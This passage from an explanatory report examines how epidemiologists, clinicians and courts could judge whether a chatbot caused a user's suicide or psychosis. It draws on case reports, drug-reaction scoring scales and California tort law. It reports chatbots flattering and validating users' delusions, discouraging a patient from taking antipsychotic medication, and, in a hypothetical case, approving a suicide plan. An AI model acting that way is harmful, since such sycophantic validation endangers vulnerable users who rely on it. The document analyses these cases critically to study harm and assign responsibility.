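Here q is the risk the whole population would face if nobody used chatbots, and s is the share of the population who both use them and come to harm. In the example, p₀ is 2, q is 3.5 and s is 2.5, all per 10,000 people, so PN is 0.6 + (2 − 3.5) / 2.5, which is 0. Finding q is difficult because it requires an experiment, or records good enough to show who was in crisis before they began using a chatbot.

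Researchers will rarely have such an experiment. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that, for ethical reasons, epidemiologists mostly observe people rather than assign exposures. Green and colleagues report that some epidemiologists therefore want to see a relative risk of 3 before they seriously consider a causal link. That threshold wouldn't have helped here. If 30% of heavy users had been in crisis instead of 20%, the relative risk would have been 3.5 even though the chatbot had no effect.

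Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, an excess fraction of only 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 100%. The trial's small average effect was misleading because terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had the choice.

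A developer with reassuring trial results could be in the same position if the people who choose to confide in chatbots differ from those who agree to take part in trials. But a small change in the data can greatly change the result of the calculation. If 15 in 1,000 trial patients had died without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would have fallen from 100% to 0%.

Chatbots offer one way around confounding that drugs don't, because two users who send exactly the same text may receive different replies by chance. If a developer could link enough such conversations to what happened to the users afterwards, it could compare people who received an approving reply with people who were just as likely to receive one but didn't.

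### How many deaths would follow a chat by chance?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) applies these shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

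These estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and acknowledged that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. It would then report 0.15%, and two thirds of the people it flagged would not be planning suicide. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because a person whose crisis lasts ten weeks may be counted ten times.

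Many users will come to harm for reasons unconnected with the chatbot. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users die by suicide each year, that one in ten of those who die told ChatGPT about their plans in their last week, and that one in twenty of these got a reply that approved. Then 80,000 users would die by suicide each year, 400 of them within a week of an approving reply, even if no reply had ever affected anyone. A collection of 400 logs with approving replies therefore can't establish general causation without an estimate of how many to expect by chance.

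National statistics wouldn't settle the matter either. If approval doubled the risk for the people who received it, the number of deaths following an approving reply would rise from 400 to 800 a year, and the chatbot would have been necessary for at least half of those 800. But total deaths among users would rise by only 0.5%, from 80,000 to 80,400, which is hard to distinguish from other year-to-year changes. The exposure to study is therefore a particular kind of reply, because the overall effect of using ChatGPT could be close to zero even if such replies caused hundreds of deaths.

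### Facts about the individual

A relative risk is an average, and it may not be accurate for anyone in the group. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 comes from a fivefold risk in 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk in the rest. If both kinds of people have the same risk without the exposure, the excess fraction is 80% for the first kind and 9% for the second. Facts about Tom help show which kind he was. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows mathematically that such facts can narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds, as long as researchers also recorded them in the studies.

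Personal facts can help rule out a rival cause. In an example from Green and colleagues, genes account for half of the cases of a disease that occur without the exposure. With the figures from the beginning of this section, that would be one of the two cases we would expect anyway. If a test shows that a patient doesn't have the genes, one expected case remains alongside the one extra case, and the excess fraction rises from a third to a half. A relative risk just over 1.5 could then be enough to make the exposure the more likely cause.

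Despair is much harder than a gene to rule out as another cause of the harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 reports, of which only 32.4% mention earlier mental illness and 5.9% mention earlier psychosis, but some people may have left it out or never had a diagnosis. Lost sleep is mentioned in 15.7% of the reports. An expert might list sleeplessness as a rival cause of a psychotic episode, but if the person was awake because of the chatbot, the sleeplessness is part of how the chatbot caused the harm.

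Earlier suicide attempts suggest that the person was in danger anyway, but how much they help the company's case depends on how the chatbot's effect combines with existing risk. Suppose Tom's earlier attempts gave him a risk of 20 in 10,000 without the chatbot, instead of 2. If heavy use adds 1 in 10,000 to anyone's risk, his rises to 21, and the excess fraction is only about 5%. If heavy use multiplies anyone's risk by 1.5, his rises to 30, and the excess fraction is still a third. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for chatbots. The dates of the attempts matter too. Adam Raine's lawyers describe attempts in March and April 2025, months after he began using ChatGPT, so these can't simply be counted as part of the risk he would have faced without it.

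When two causes reinforce each other, both can be probable but-for causes. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking, 5 for asbestos, and 50 to 60 for both together. If the combined figure is 50, a person exposed to both would have had a tenth of the risk without smoking (5 against 50) and a fifth without asbestos (10 against 50). The excess fraction is therefore 90% for smoking and 80% for asbestos. Sanders and colleagues point out that such probabilities can add up to more than 100%, so a high figure for Tom's depression would not imply a low one for the chatbot.

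Evidence from the log can be weighed with the rule that the woman in the vaccine example used to update her beliefs:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the chatbot was necessary / chance of the evidence if it wasn't)

Suppose an investigator starts from a PN of one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. Tom's last note repeats the chatbot's phrase "a kind of clarity". If the investigator expects this kind of repetition in 40% of cases where the chatbot was necessary and 10% of cases where it wasn't, the odds quadruple to 2 to 1, and PN rises to two thirds. Both percentages are guesses, and people also pick up phrases from chatbots without changing what they do. But writing the guesses down lets the other side's expert challenge them.

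Timing is weaker evidence that a chatbot's reply contributed to a death than it looks. Sanders and colleagues note that courts accept a causal claim more readily when an injury immediately follows an exposure and nothing else could explain it. Tom died two days after message 3,900, but he had described his plan because his crisis was already severe, so he was likely to die soon with or without the reply. The timing would be stronger evidence if he had mentioned the plan for weeks without acting on it, then begun to prepare within an hour of the reply. If he had finished preparing before the reply, that would be evidence against the reply having contributed.

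A very specific reply can be better evidence. Asbestosis is called a signature disease because only asbestos causes it. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot's reply is a false detail that the user could hardly have found elsewhere, such as an invented rule about combining two medicines. If the user followed that rule exactly, the reply almost certainly shaped what he did, but he might have taken the same risk without it.

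### Harm that came sooner or was worse

The excess fraction counts extra harms, so it can miss harms that the exposure only brought forward. Suppose one person a month dies in a group without chatbots. In an otherwise identical group, chatbots bring every death forward by a month. After a year, 13 people have died in the chatbot group and 12 in the other. The relative risk is about 1.08 and the excess fraction 8%, yet all 13 died early because of the chatbots. Green and colleagues warn that the relative risk understates the probability of causation in such cases.

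Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes this, arguing that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for separate periods after the exposure begins. That helps only partly. In the example, two people die in the first month with chatbots and one without, a relative risk of 2. In every later month, one person dies in each group, so the relative risk is 1, even though the 11 later deaths with chatbots also came a month early.

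A chatbot can also worsen an illness it didn't start, as the Vanderbilt researchers judged had happened in 18 of their 28 patients. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the calculation to outcomes with several degrees of severity. Suppose that, of 100 people at risk who use a chatbot, 10 have a severe psychotic episode and 20 a mild one, while of 100 similar people who don't, 4 have a severe episode and 26 a mild one. Thirty people in each group have an episode, so a study that recorded only whether someone became psychotic would find a relative risk of 1, but the relative risk of a severe episode is 2.5. If the chatbot never makes anyone better, it started none of the episodes, but six of the ten severe ones would have been mild without it.

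## What can clinicians and other expert reviewers conclude about one case?

Courts and developers often ask an expert, such as a psychiatrist, to read one person's records and give an opinion on whether a chatbot contributed to the harm. Such experts can learn a good deal about the person's state of mind and the order of events, but they have less basis for judging what the chatbot contributed.

### Reconstructing a person's last months

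When someone has died, the usual method is the psychological autopsy, which reconstructs the person's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew them. Edwin Shneidman invented it to help forensic examiners tell suicides from killings, and researchers soon adopted it to study why people die by suicide, according to *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut*.

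An investigator of Tom's death would collect his medical records, the police report and the conversation log, then interview people who knew different sides of him, such as his sister and his former wife. She would start with open questions, then use standard questionnaires that can yield a psychiatric diagnosis. She would then arrange everything by date and look for contradictions. She should expect some, since *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment* notes that informants' accounts are commonly inconsistent. Studies have used between one and ten informants per death, and there is no agreed rule on the number.

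Relatives may not know the relevant facts, or may withhold them, as *Suicide or accident?* warns. Grief also distorts memory, and can make the person's earlier problems seem smaller or larger than they were. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* points out that people tend to remember the dead positively and forget their problems, but that a diagnosis of depression made after the death may help a family explain it. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* adds that informants who know about the suicide may exaggerate how impulsive the person was. The chatbot will look more important than it was if Tom's sister has forgotten his earlier crises, and less important if she now sees signs of depression throughout his childhood.

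To check for such errors, the researchers studying children and adolescents also interviewed parents of children who had died in accidents and parents of living children. On some measures, both groups of dead children appeared to have had fewer problems than the living ones, which suggests that bereaved parents under-report problems.

A log fills a gap in this method, because relatives seldom know what someone read or wrote online. *Completed Suicide With Violent and Non-violent Methods by the Elderly* left out the influence of media partly for that reason. Tom also wrote his messages before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have influenced them. The investigator should interview his sister before she reads the log, or she may start to remember the spring as the log describes it.

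Even a thorough psychological autopsy gives only an informed guess about a state of mind that nobody can observe any more, and *The epistemology of death* questions whether such guesses can be proved wrong. An autopsy often helps most with the causal question by providing a date, such as the day Tom finished his preparations.

### What a log adds to a case report

Doctors can examine a living patient, and they publish unusual cases as case reports. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis. She began using GPT-4o after losing 36 hours of sleep on call. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI copy of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless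 night using the chatbot. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

A doctor who heard only what she said in hospital, including her belief that ChatGPT was testing her, might have concluded that the chatbot was merely the subject of her delusion, as a television might have been. The log showed that ChatGPT had warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it had also listed his "digital footprints", told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and written, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She had pressed it to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

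Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the woman's delusions. The log supports the claim that ChatGPT supplied material for those delusions. It is weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT, because the idea that she was meant to find her brother seems to have come from her.

The doctors also considered other causes: her mood disorder, her prescribed stimulant, her lack of sleep and what she called a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". She had already gone 36 hours without sleep when she opened ChatGPT, so the chatbot can't have caused that first sleep loss, though it may well have helped keep her awake the second time. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science (*Diagnostic dilemma*) that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That seems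 right, but it leaves open whether the chatbot was a contributing cause.

Reviewers can learn more from a chat log about a narrower harm than about the illness as a whole. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights. In the transcript he gave Shah and Morrin, who treated him, ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." They still consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

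The evidence is better for one of his decisions. In the emergency department, he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and cited advice from a chatbot. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT, so he might have refused it the first time without the advice. Shah and Morrin also had only one of his conversations and couldn't rule out that he had asked for a supportive tone in another.

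Some experts have only the transcripts. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) recounts a press report in which the psychiatrist Keith Sakata reviewed a 56-year-old American's chats with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had told the man that he was right to feel watched. Sakata recognised a typical course of psychosis, with persecutory and religious delusions. A psychiatrist can find symptoms in a log, but a typical course is also roughly what one would expect if the psychosis had developed without a chatbot.

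### A poisoning without a log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors traced his paranoia and hallucinations to bromide. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online, because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said he had read in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride.

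The link from bromide to psychosis is strong. Bromide is a known cause of such symptoms, and his blood contained 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving, without medication. (The doctors had also given him an antipsychotic, which may have speeded his recovery.)

The link between ChatGPT and the patient's bromide use depends on his memory. The doctors had no conversation log and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They therefore asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning.

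The doctors' test makes his account more credible because it shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer. It can't show what he was told, which the doctors acknowledge they will never know for certain. As they describe it, their question did not mention food. He may have asked about his diet and ignored a warning, but if he asked about cleaning products, the answer may have been correct.

The doctors also consider it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. But without the chatbot, the man might have used a search engine, since he was already reading about salt on his own. Nobody tested what he would have found that way.

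### Scoring a case like a drug reaction

Drug safety agencies have long had to judge whether a medicine made a particular patient ill. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto, Sellers et al., 1981) introduced a widely used questionnaire for this. A reviewer answers ten questions and adds up the points, with 0 for "do not know". According to LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver, the drug is a definite cause of the reaction if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. Tom's death might score as follows if we treat the chatbot as the drug.

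| Question (shortened) | Yes | No | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 (disputed) |
| Did the event come after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Could another cause alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | −1 (depression) |
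| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Was there a toxic concentration in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Did its severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unclear) |
| Had the person reacted similarly before? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **2 (possible)** |

This result depends on how the reviewer classifies Tom's depression. Under the instructions in LiverTox, a factor that only makes someone susceptible is not an alternative cause. A reviewer who classifies the depression that way, and has ruled out everything else, would score the question about alternative causes +2 instead of −1. Tom's total would rise to 5, making the chatbot a "probable" cause on the same facts.

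A more serious flaw is that no question covers what the chatbot wrote. Tom would score 2 even if every reply had urged him to get help. The omission makes sense for a drug, since every pill in the packet is the same. Chatbot replies vary, so a reviewer has to define the exposure more narrowly, for example as replies that approve of suicide.

The other common system, WHO-UMC, comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization. The reviewer chooses a category instead of scoring points. The categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", plus two for cases that lack the necessary information. Both systems rely on much the same criteria, some of which suit conversations much better than others.

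**Timing** is the criterion that carries over best from drug cases to chatbot cases, because a log records when each message was sent. But pharmacologists know roughly how fast a drug acts, whereas nobody knows whether an approving reply causes harm within minutes or over weeks, so almost any interval can seem reasonable. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in such conversations rarely appears at a single tipping point, so looking for one decisive message may be a mistake.

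**Improvement on stopping** is useful for delusions but not for deaths. It is still hard to interpret, because a hospital usually takes away the chatbot, restores sleep and gives medication all at once. Ms. A's doctors also stopped her stimulant. Tom's log might contain an accidental test. Suppose his phone broke in April, leaving him without the chatbot for ten days, and his sister remembers that he slept and ate better during that time. That would be modest evidence that the chatbot contributed, and stronger evidence if he got worse again soon after the phone was repaired.

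**Return on resuming** is often the most persuasive sign that a drug caused the harm, though doctors can rarely justify giving a suspect drug again. Ms. A resumed using ChatGPT of her own accord. Three months after her first hospital stay, she was using it intensively and her delusions returned. Awarding two points for this would be hasty, because her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had just lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT also now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They think the relapse supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal.

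The drug criteria fail most badly on **alternative causes**. If an existing disease could also explain the harm, the WHO-UMC system rates the case as only "possible". Tom's case would get that label, as would almost any severely depressed user's, however terrible the chatbot's replies. The criterion treats the illness and the chatbot as competing explanations, although they may have acted together.

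**Dose** could mean the number of messages but, as in Adam Raine's case, a rising count may only reflect a worsening condition. The share of replies that approved of Tom's despair would be a better measure, provided the reviewer also checks whether his messages had become more despairing first.

WHO-UMC warns that its system can't prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. An expert who calls a chatbot a "possible" cause is saying little more than that the timing fits and that something else could also explain the harm.

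### Instruments made for chatbots

There appears to be no validated instrument yet for deciding whether a chatbot contributed to one person's harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes that psychiatrists take a "technological history" by asking which chatbots a patient uses and when, whether use cuts into sleep, how attached the patient is, whether replies have influenced important beliefs or decisions, and what happens when the patient goes without the chatbot. The answers would provide most of the facts that the drug criteria require, but the proposal has no rule for reaching a verdict from them.

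A second approach sorts cases by the role the chatbot played. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the journal version of the Vanderbilt study, used four categories:

- a catalyst sets off symptoms in someone previously healthy;
- an amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas;
- a coauthor develops a harmful story with the user through dialogue;
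- an object is merely what the delusion is about.

Besides the 18 amplifier cases mentioned earlier, the raters counted six object cases and three catalyst cases among the 28 patients, and left one unclassified. They found no coauthor cases, as one would expect given that they worked from medical notes, because seeing a story develop normally requires the conversation. They agreed on 83.3% of these classifications. Bergson and colleagues say that the scheme is not clinically validated. Its categories also assume an answer about causation, since anyone who calls a chatbot an amplifier has already decided that it made the patient worse.

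### How often do reviewers agree?

If two competent reviewers reach different verdicts on the same file, at least one of them is wrong. Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge whether drugs had caused 63 suspected adverse reactions. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 38% to 63% of the cases, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21 to 0.40. Agreement rose considerably when the reviewers used a scale that Naranjo and colleagues had developed for these judgments.

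Others have had less success with the Naranjo scale. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the scale agreed in 45% of cases (kappa 0.17). With a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed in 72% (kappa 0.71). This is a good reason to design a scale for chatbots rather than borrow one. Missing information is also a problem. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

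More detailed rules don't guarantee more agreement. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had four experienced reviewers assess 48 cases, with two reviewers applying each method to each case. Reviewers using the loosely worded WHO-UMC categories agreed exactly on 34 cases (kappa 0.61). With the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on the Naranjo scale, they agreed on only 22 (kappa 0.27). They were unsure how to use the flowchart when the patient had died, which would matter in many chatbot cases. Reviewers also had their own tendencies. With either method, one tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". In a lawsuit, the choice of expert could therefore affect the verdict.

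Reviewers seem to find it especially hard to agree on whether a harm was preventable. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether 50 drug reactions had been avoidable, and their kappa was 0.31. Judging whether a safer reply would have saved Tom is at least as difficult.

High agreement would not prove that the reviewers were right, because they could all share a mistaken assumption or be swayed by knowing that the patient died. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo* (2015) notes that there is no true gold standard to check such verdicts against.

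### A fairer test

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Suppose Tom writes "I'm just so tired" in message 3,871. A reviewer who knows that he died may read this as a warning that the chatbot missed, but would probably read the same words from a living user as a remark about work.

The remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* describes a study in which two blinded clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to 79 messages with psychotic content and 79 matched messages without it, so blinding is feasible for single replies. It is harder for a whole log because the ending can reveal the outcome, as in Tom's case, where the log stops when he dies. The organisers would have to cut every log at a comparable point, such as 24 hours after the user first describes a plan, and choose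 reviewers who don't recognise the case from the news.

Reviewers should write down their criteria before anyone reads the log, including what counts as approval, what counts as a worsening of Tom's state, and which alternative reply they will compare with the chatbot's. Otherwise a reviewer who comes across a shocking message can stretch the definition of approval to include it.

The reviewers also need other people's logs. Suppose they receive Tom's logs mixed in with those of 30 users of similar age and health who described similar plans, received approving replies and were alive six months later. If the reviewers can't tell that Tom was in greater danger, the warning signs that seem obvious now weren't obvious at the time. If the 30 survivors received as much approval as he did, approval alone doesn't explain his death. It could still have contributed, just as smoking causes lung cancer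 even though most smokers never get it.

Comparing Tom with a different group, people who died after describing a plan to a chatbot that did not approve of it, would help to answer the counterfactual question. If they also typically acted within two days, Tom's two-day interval after message 3,900 would look less remarkable. *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that there is a lack of data on the many heavy users who come to no apparent harm. Developers hold most of the logs, but they would also need to find out what happened to the users.

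Blinding can also separate Tom's messages from the chatbot's. One panel reads only what Tom wrote and marks the moments when his state clearly worsened. Another reads only the replies and marks those that approved of his despair. Suppose the first panel finds five turning points and the second finds 20 approving replies. If Tom chatted for 400 hours, the one-hour periods after the approving replies make up at most 5% of that time, so we would expect about one turning point in 20 to fall within them by chance. If three of the five do, coincidence is a poor explanation, because the probability of that many falling there by chance is only about 0.1%. Confounding remains possible, because a very dark message from Tom could have led to both the approval and the worsening. The panels would therefore have to check what he wrote just before each approving reply.

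Each reviewer should record a verdict before talking to the others. Researchers often settle disagreements in a meeting or by majority vote. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, for example, used the majority view of three experts as the correct answer. If reviewers investigating a death split three to two, the final report should say so, because the split is important information.

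The reviewers should learn that Tom died only after they have given their first verdicts. They should then read his medical records and the interviews and revise their verdicts, and the organisers should keep both versions. To check for hindsight bias, the organisers can give a separate group the same cut log and tell them from the start that he died. If the blinded reviewers put his risk of acting that week at 10% on average and the informed group at 60%, the difference is due to knowing the outcome, since both groups read the same log.

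## What must be proved in court?

Suppose Tom's parents sue the chatbot's developer in California over his death. If they claim negligence, they must prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused his death. The breach must be a cause in fact, meaning that it made a difference to what happened. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that its connection to the death is close enough for the company to have to pay under the law.

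### More likely than not

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that each of these points is more likely true than not. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. The result is normally all or nothing. If jurors think there is a 51% chance that the company's failure caused Tom's death, his parents can recover full damages, but at 49% they get nothing. An expert who will only call the chatbot a "possible" cause therefore does little to help the parents prove their case.

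The standard is hardest to meet when the causal story has many steps. Suppose the parents argue that staff should have alerted Tom's sister in April. Jurors might see an 80% chance that she would have responded, an 80% chance that she would then have got him to a doctor, and a 75% chance that treatment would then have kept him alive. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%.

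### California's substantial-factor test

Many courts ask jurors whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. California instead asks whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Ayanian notes that the state's Supreme Court held this to be the proper test for negligence in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In that case, a 12-year-old who could not swim drowned in a lake while a friend's parents were looking after him. The jury found that the couple had been careless, but that their carelessness was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The court considered the "proximate cause" instruction misleading because jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. The same misunderstanding would defeat most claims over a suicide, since the nearest cause is the person's own act.

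California's current standard civil jury instruction 430 defines a substantial factor as "a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". It must be "more than a remote or trivial factor", but it "does not have to be the only cause of the harm". Under an optional last sentence, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

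That last sentence brings back the but-for test. Judges should leave the sentence out when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as in the example where a stranger on a forum also urged Tom to go ahead. Lawyers may therefore dispute whether the jury should hear it. The company would want it included so it could argue that Tom's depression would have killed him that week anyway. To have it left out, the parents would need evidence that the chatbot's approval was enough by itself to cause his death, which is hard to show for a man who was already so ill.

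The "substantial factor" test is less demanding than its name suggests. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court explained that the test excludes causes that play only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part. Jurors could believe that Tom's depression contributed far more than message 3,900 and still find against the company.

English courts also start from the but-for test. But since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a foundry worker had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, a claimant can sometimes win by showing that the defendant's breach made a "material contribution" to an illness, meaning a more than negligible one. It is uncertain how far this would help in a claim over a suicide with several psychological causes.

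### Proximate cause

Courts use proximate cause to limit which but-for causes can lead to liability. They mainly consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether it was the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Tom would not have received message 3,900 if nobody had invented the computer, but no court would hold its inventors liable. Suppose Tom had been so absorbed in the message that he walked in front of a car. The message would be a but-for cause of the accident, but approving of a suicide plan is careless because of the risk of suicide, so the accident would not be the kind of harm that made the message careless.

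It is enough that the company could have foreseen this general kind of harm when it acted, even if it could not have foreseen Tom's divorce or the date of his death. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes further, arguing that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. That may be right for recent deaths, but earlier cases require evidence from before the death. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died. His parents need to show what the company knew before he died, and the 377 flags that its own software put on messages in his account should help them.

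### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

A defendant may not be liable even for a foreseeable harm if somebody's deliberate act came between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as such an act, because the person chose it. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court kept this rule for people who understood what they were doing and could have stopped themselves, but recognised two exceptions. A careless defendant remains liable if the carelessness produced an uncontrollable impulse to die. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable even without such an impulse, if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

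The first exception fits a psychotic user better than it fits Tom. If the log shows him weighing his plan calmly for weeks, the company will cite this as evidence that he was in control. His parents could respond that someone can plan carefully while severe depression keeps them from seeing any other option. The second exception requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when the complaint is that a company wanted users to keep chatting.

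Courts also hold hospitals and jails responsible for some suicides, because preventing suicide is part of their job. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital that failed to protect a patient it had admitted after a suicide attempt. Tom's parents might argue that a company whose chatbot acts as a confidant takes on a similar duty. That argument would have to overcome *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the same court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. But the parents allege that the chatbot approved of Tom's plan, which is worse than failing to refer him.

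Similar rules apply when the deliberate act is a crime against someone else. A stranger's crime usually breaks the chain of causation, but not if the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. For example, a caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked can't avoid liability for a burglary just because someone else committed it.

### Comparative fault

Jurors who find a developer liable can still divide responsibility among everyone whose fault contributed to the death, including the person who died. Suppose they assign 50% to the developer, 30% to Tom and 20% to the stranger on the forum. They value Tom's parents' financial losses at $1 million and the loss of his companionship at $2 million. In California, Tom's 30% is deducted from both sums. The developer owes 50% of the $2 million, which is $1 million. It also owes 50% of the financial losses and may have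 to cover the stranger's 20% of them, which would bring that part to $700,000.

These percentages describe responsibility, not the probability of causation. If jurors think there is only a 30% chance that the chatbot made any difference, they should award nothing, not 30% of the losses. The effect of a plaintiff's own fault also varies by state. Florida changed its law in 2023 so that in most negligence cases a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing, whereas in California the same plaintiff would receive a reduced award.

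### How the claim changes the comparison

Many families also sue under product liability law. In a design-defect claim, they compare the actual chatbot with a safer design. The petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) alleges several defects in ChatGPT, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. Each alleged defect needs its own comparison. If Tom's parents object to the memory feature, they have to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had forgotten his earlier conversations, not just that he would have lived if he had never used it.

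California law makes other parts of such a claim easier to prove. Under one of the two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Much of what the family must prove under that test is therefore causation.

A family may not need to trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. Developers may object, as National Law Review points out, that nobody can do this, so the usual analysis of alternative designs doesn't work. But the family could instead compare the actual model with a safer one that the company could have used. Suppose that replays of Tom's conversation produce approval in 15% of runs with the actual model and in 1% with the safer one. The chance that the safer model would have prevented the approval is then at least (15 − 1) / 15,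 or 93%, by Tian and Pearl's lower bound. The replays don't show how likely Tom was to survive without the approval. His parents would still need to persuade the jury that this chance was at least 54%, because 0.93 × 0.54 is just over one half.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that someone would have read and followed an adequate warning. Many such claims fail on this point. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow alleged that Pfizer had not warned that its antidepressant could lead to suicide. A federal appeals court, applying California law, ruled against her because the prescribing doctor had testified that he did not read the warnings supplied with the drug, so a stronger warning would not have changed his decision. Courts in some states instead presume that people would have heeded a proper warning, and the company must prove otherwise.

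Whether a chatbot warning would have made a difference depends largely on who would have seen it. Tom might have clicked past a notice on his screen in January, when he was using the chatbot for company and felt no danger. If the user is a child, a notice to parents could have more effect, provided the parents know about the account and can control it.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

As of 5 December 2026, no court or jury appears to have decided, after hearing the evidence, whether a chatbot caused anyone's death or injury. The rulings so far concern whether lawsuits can proceed, and in which court.

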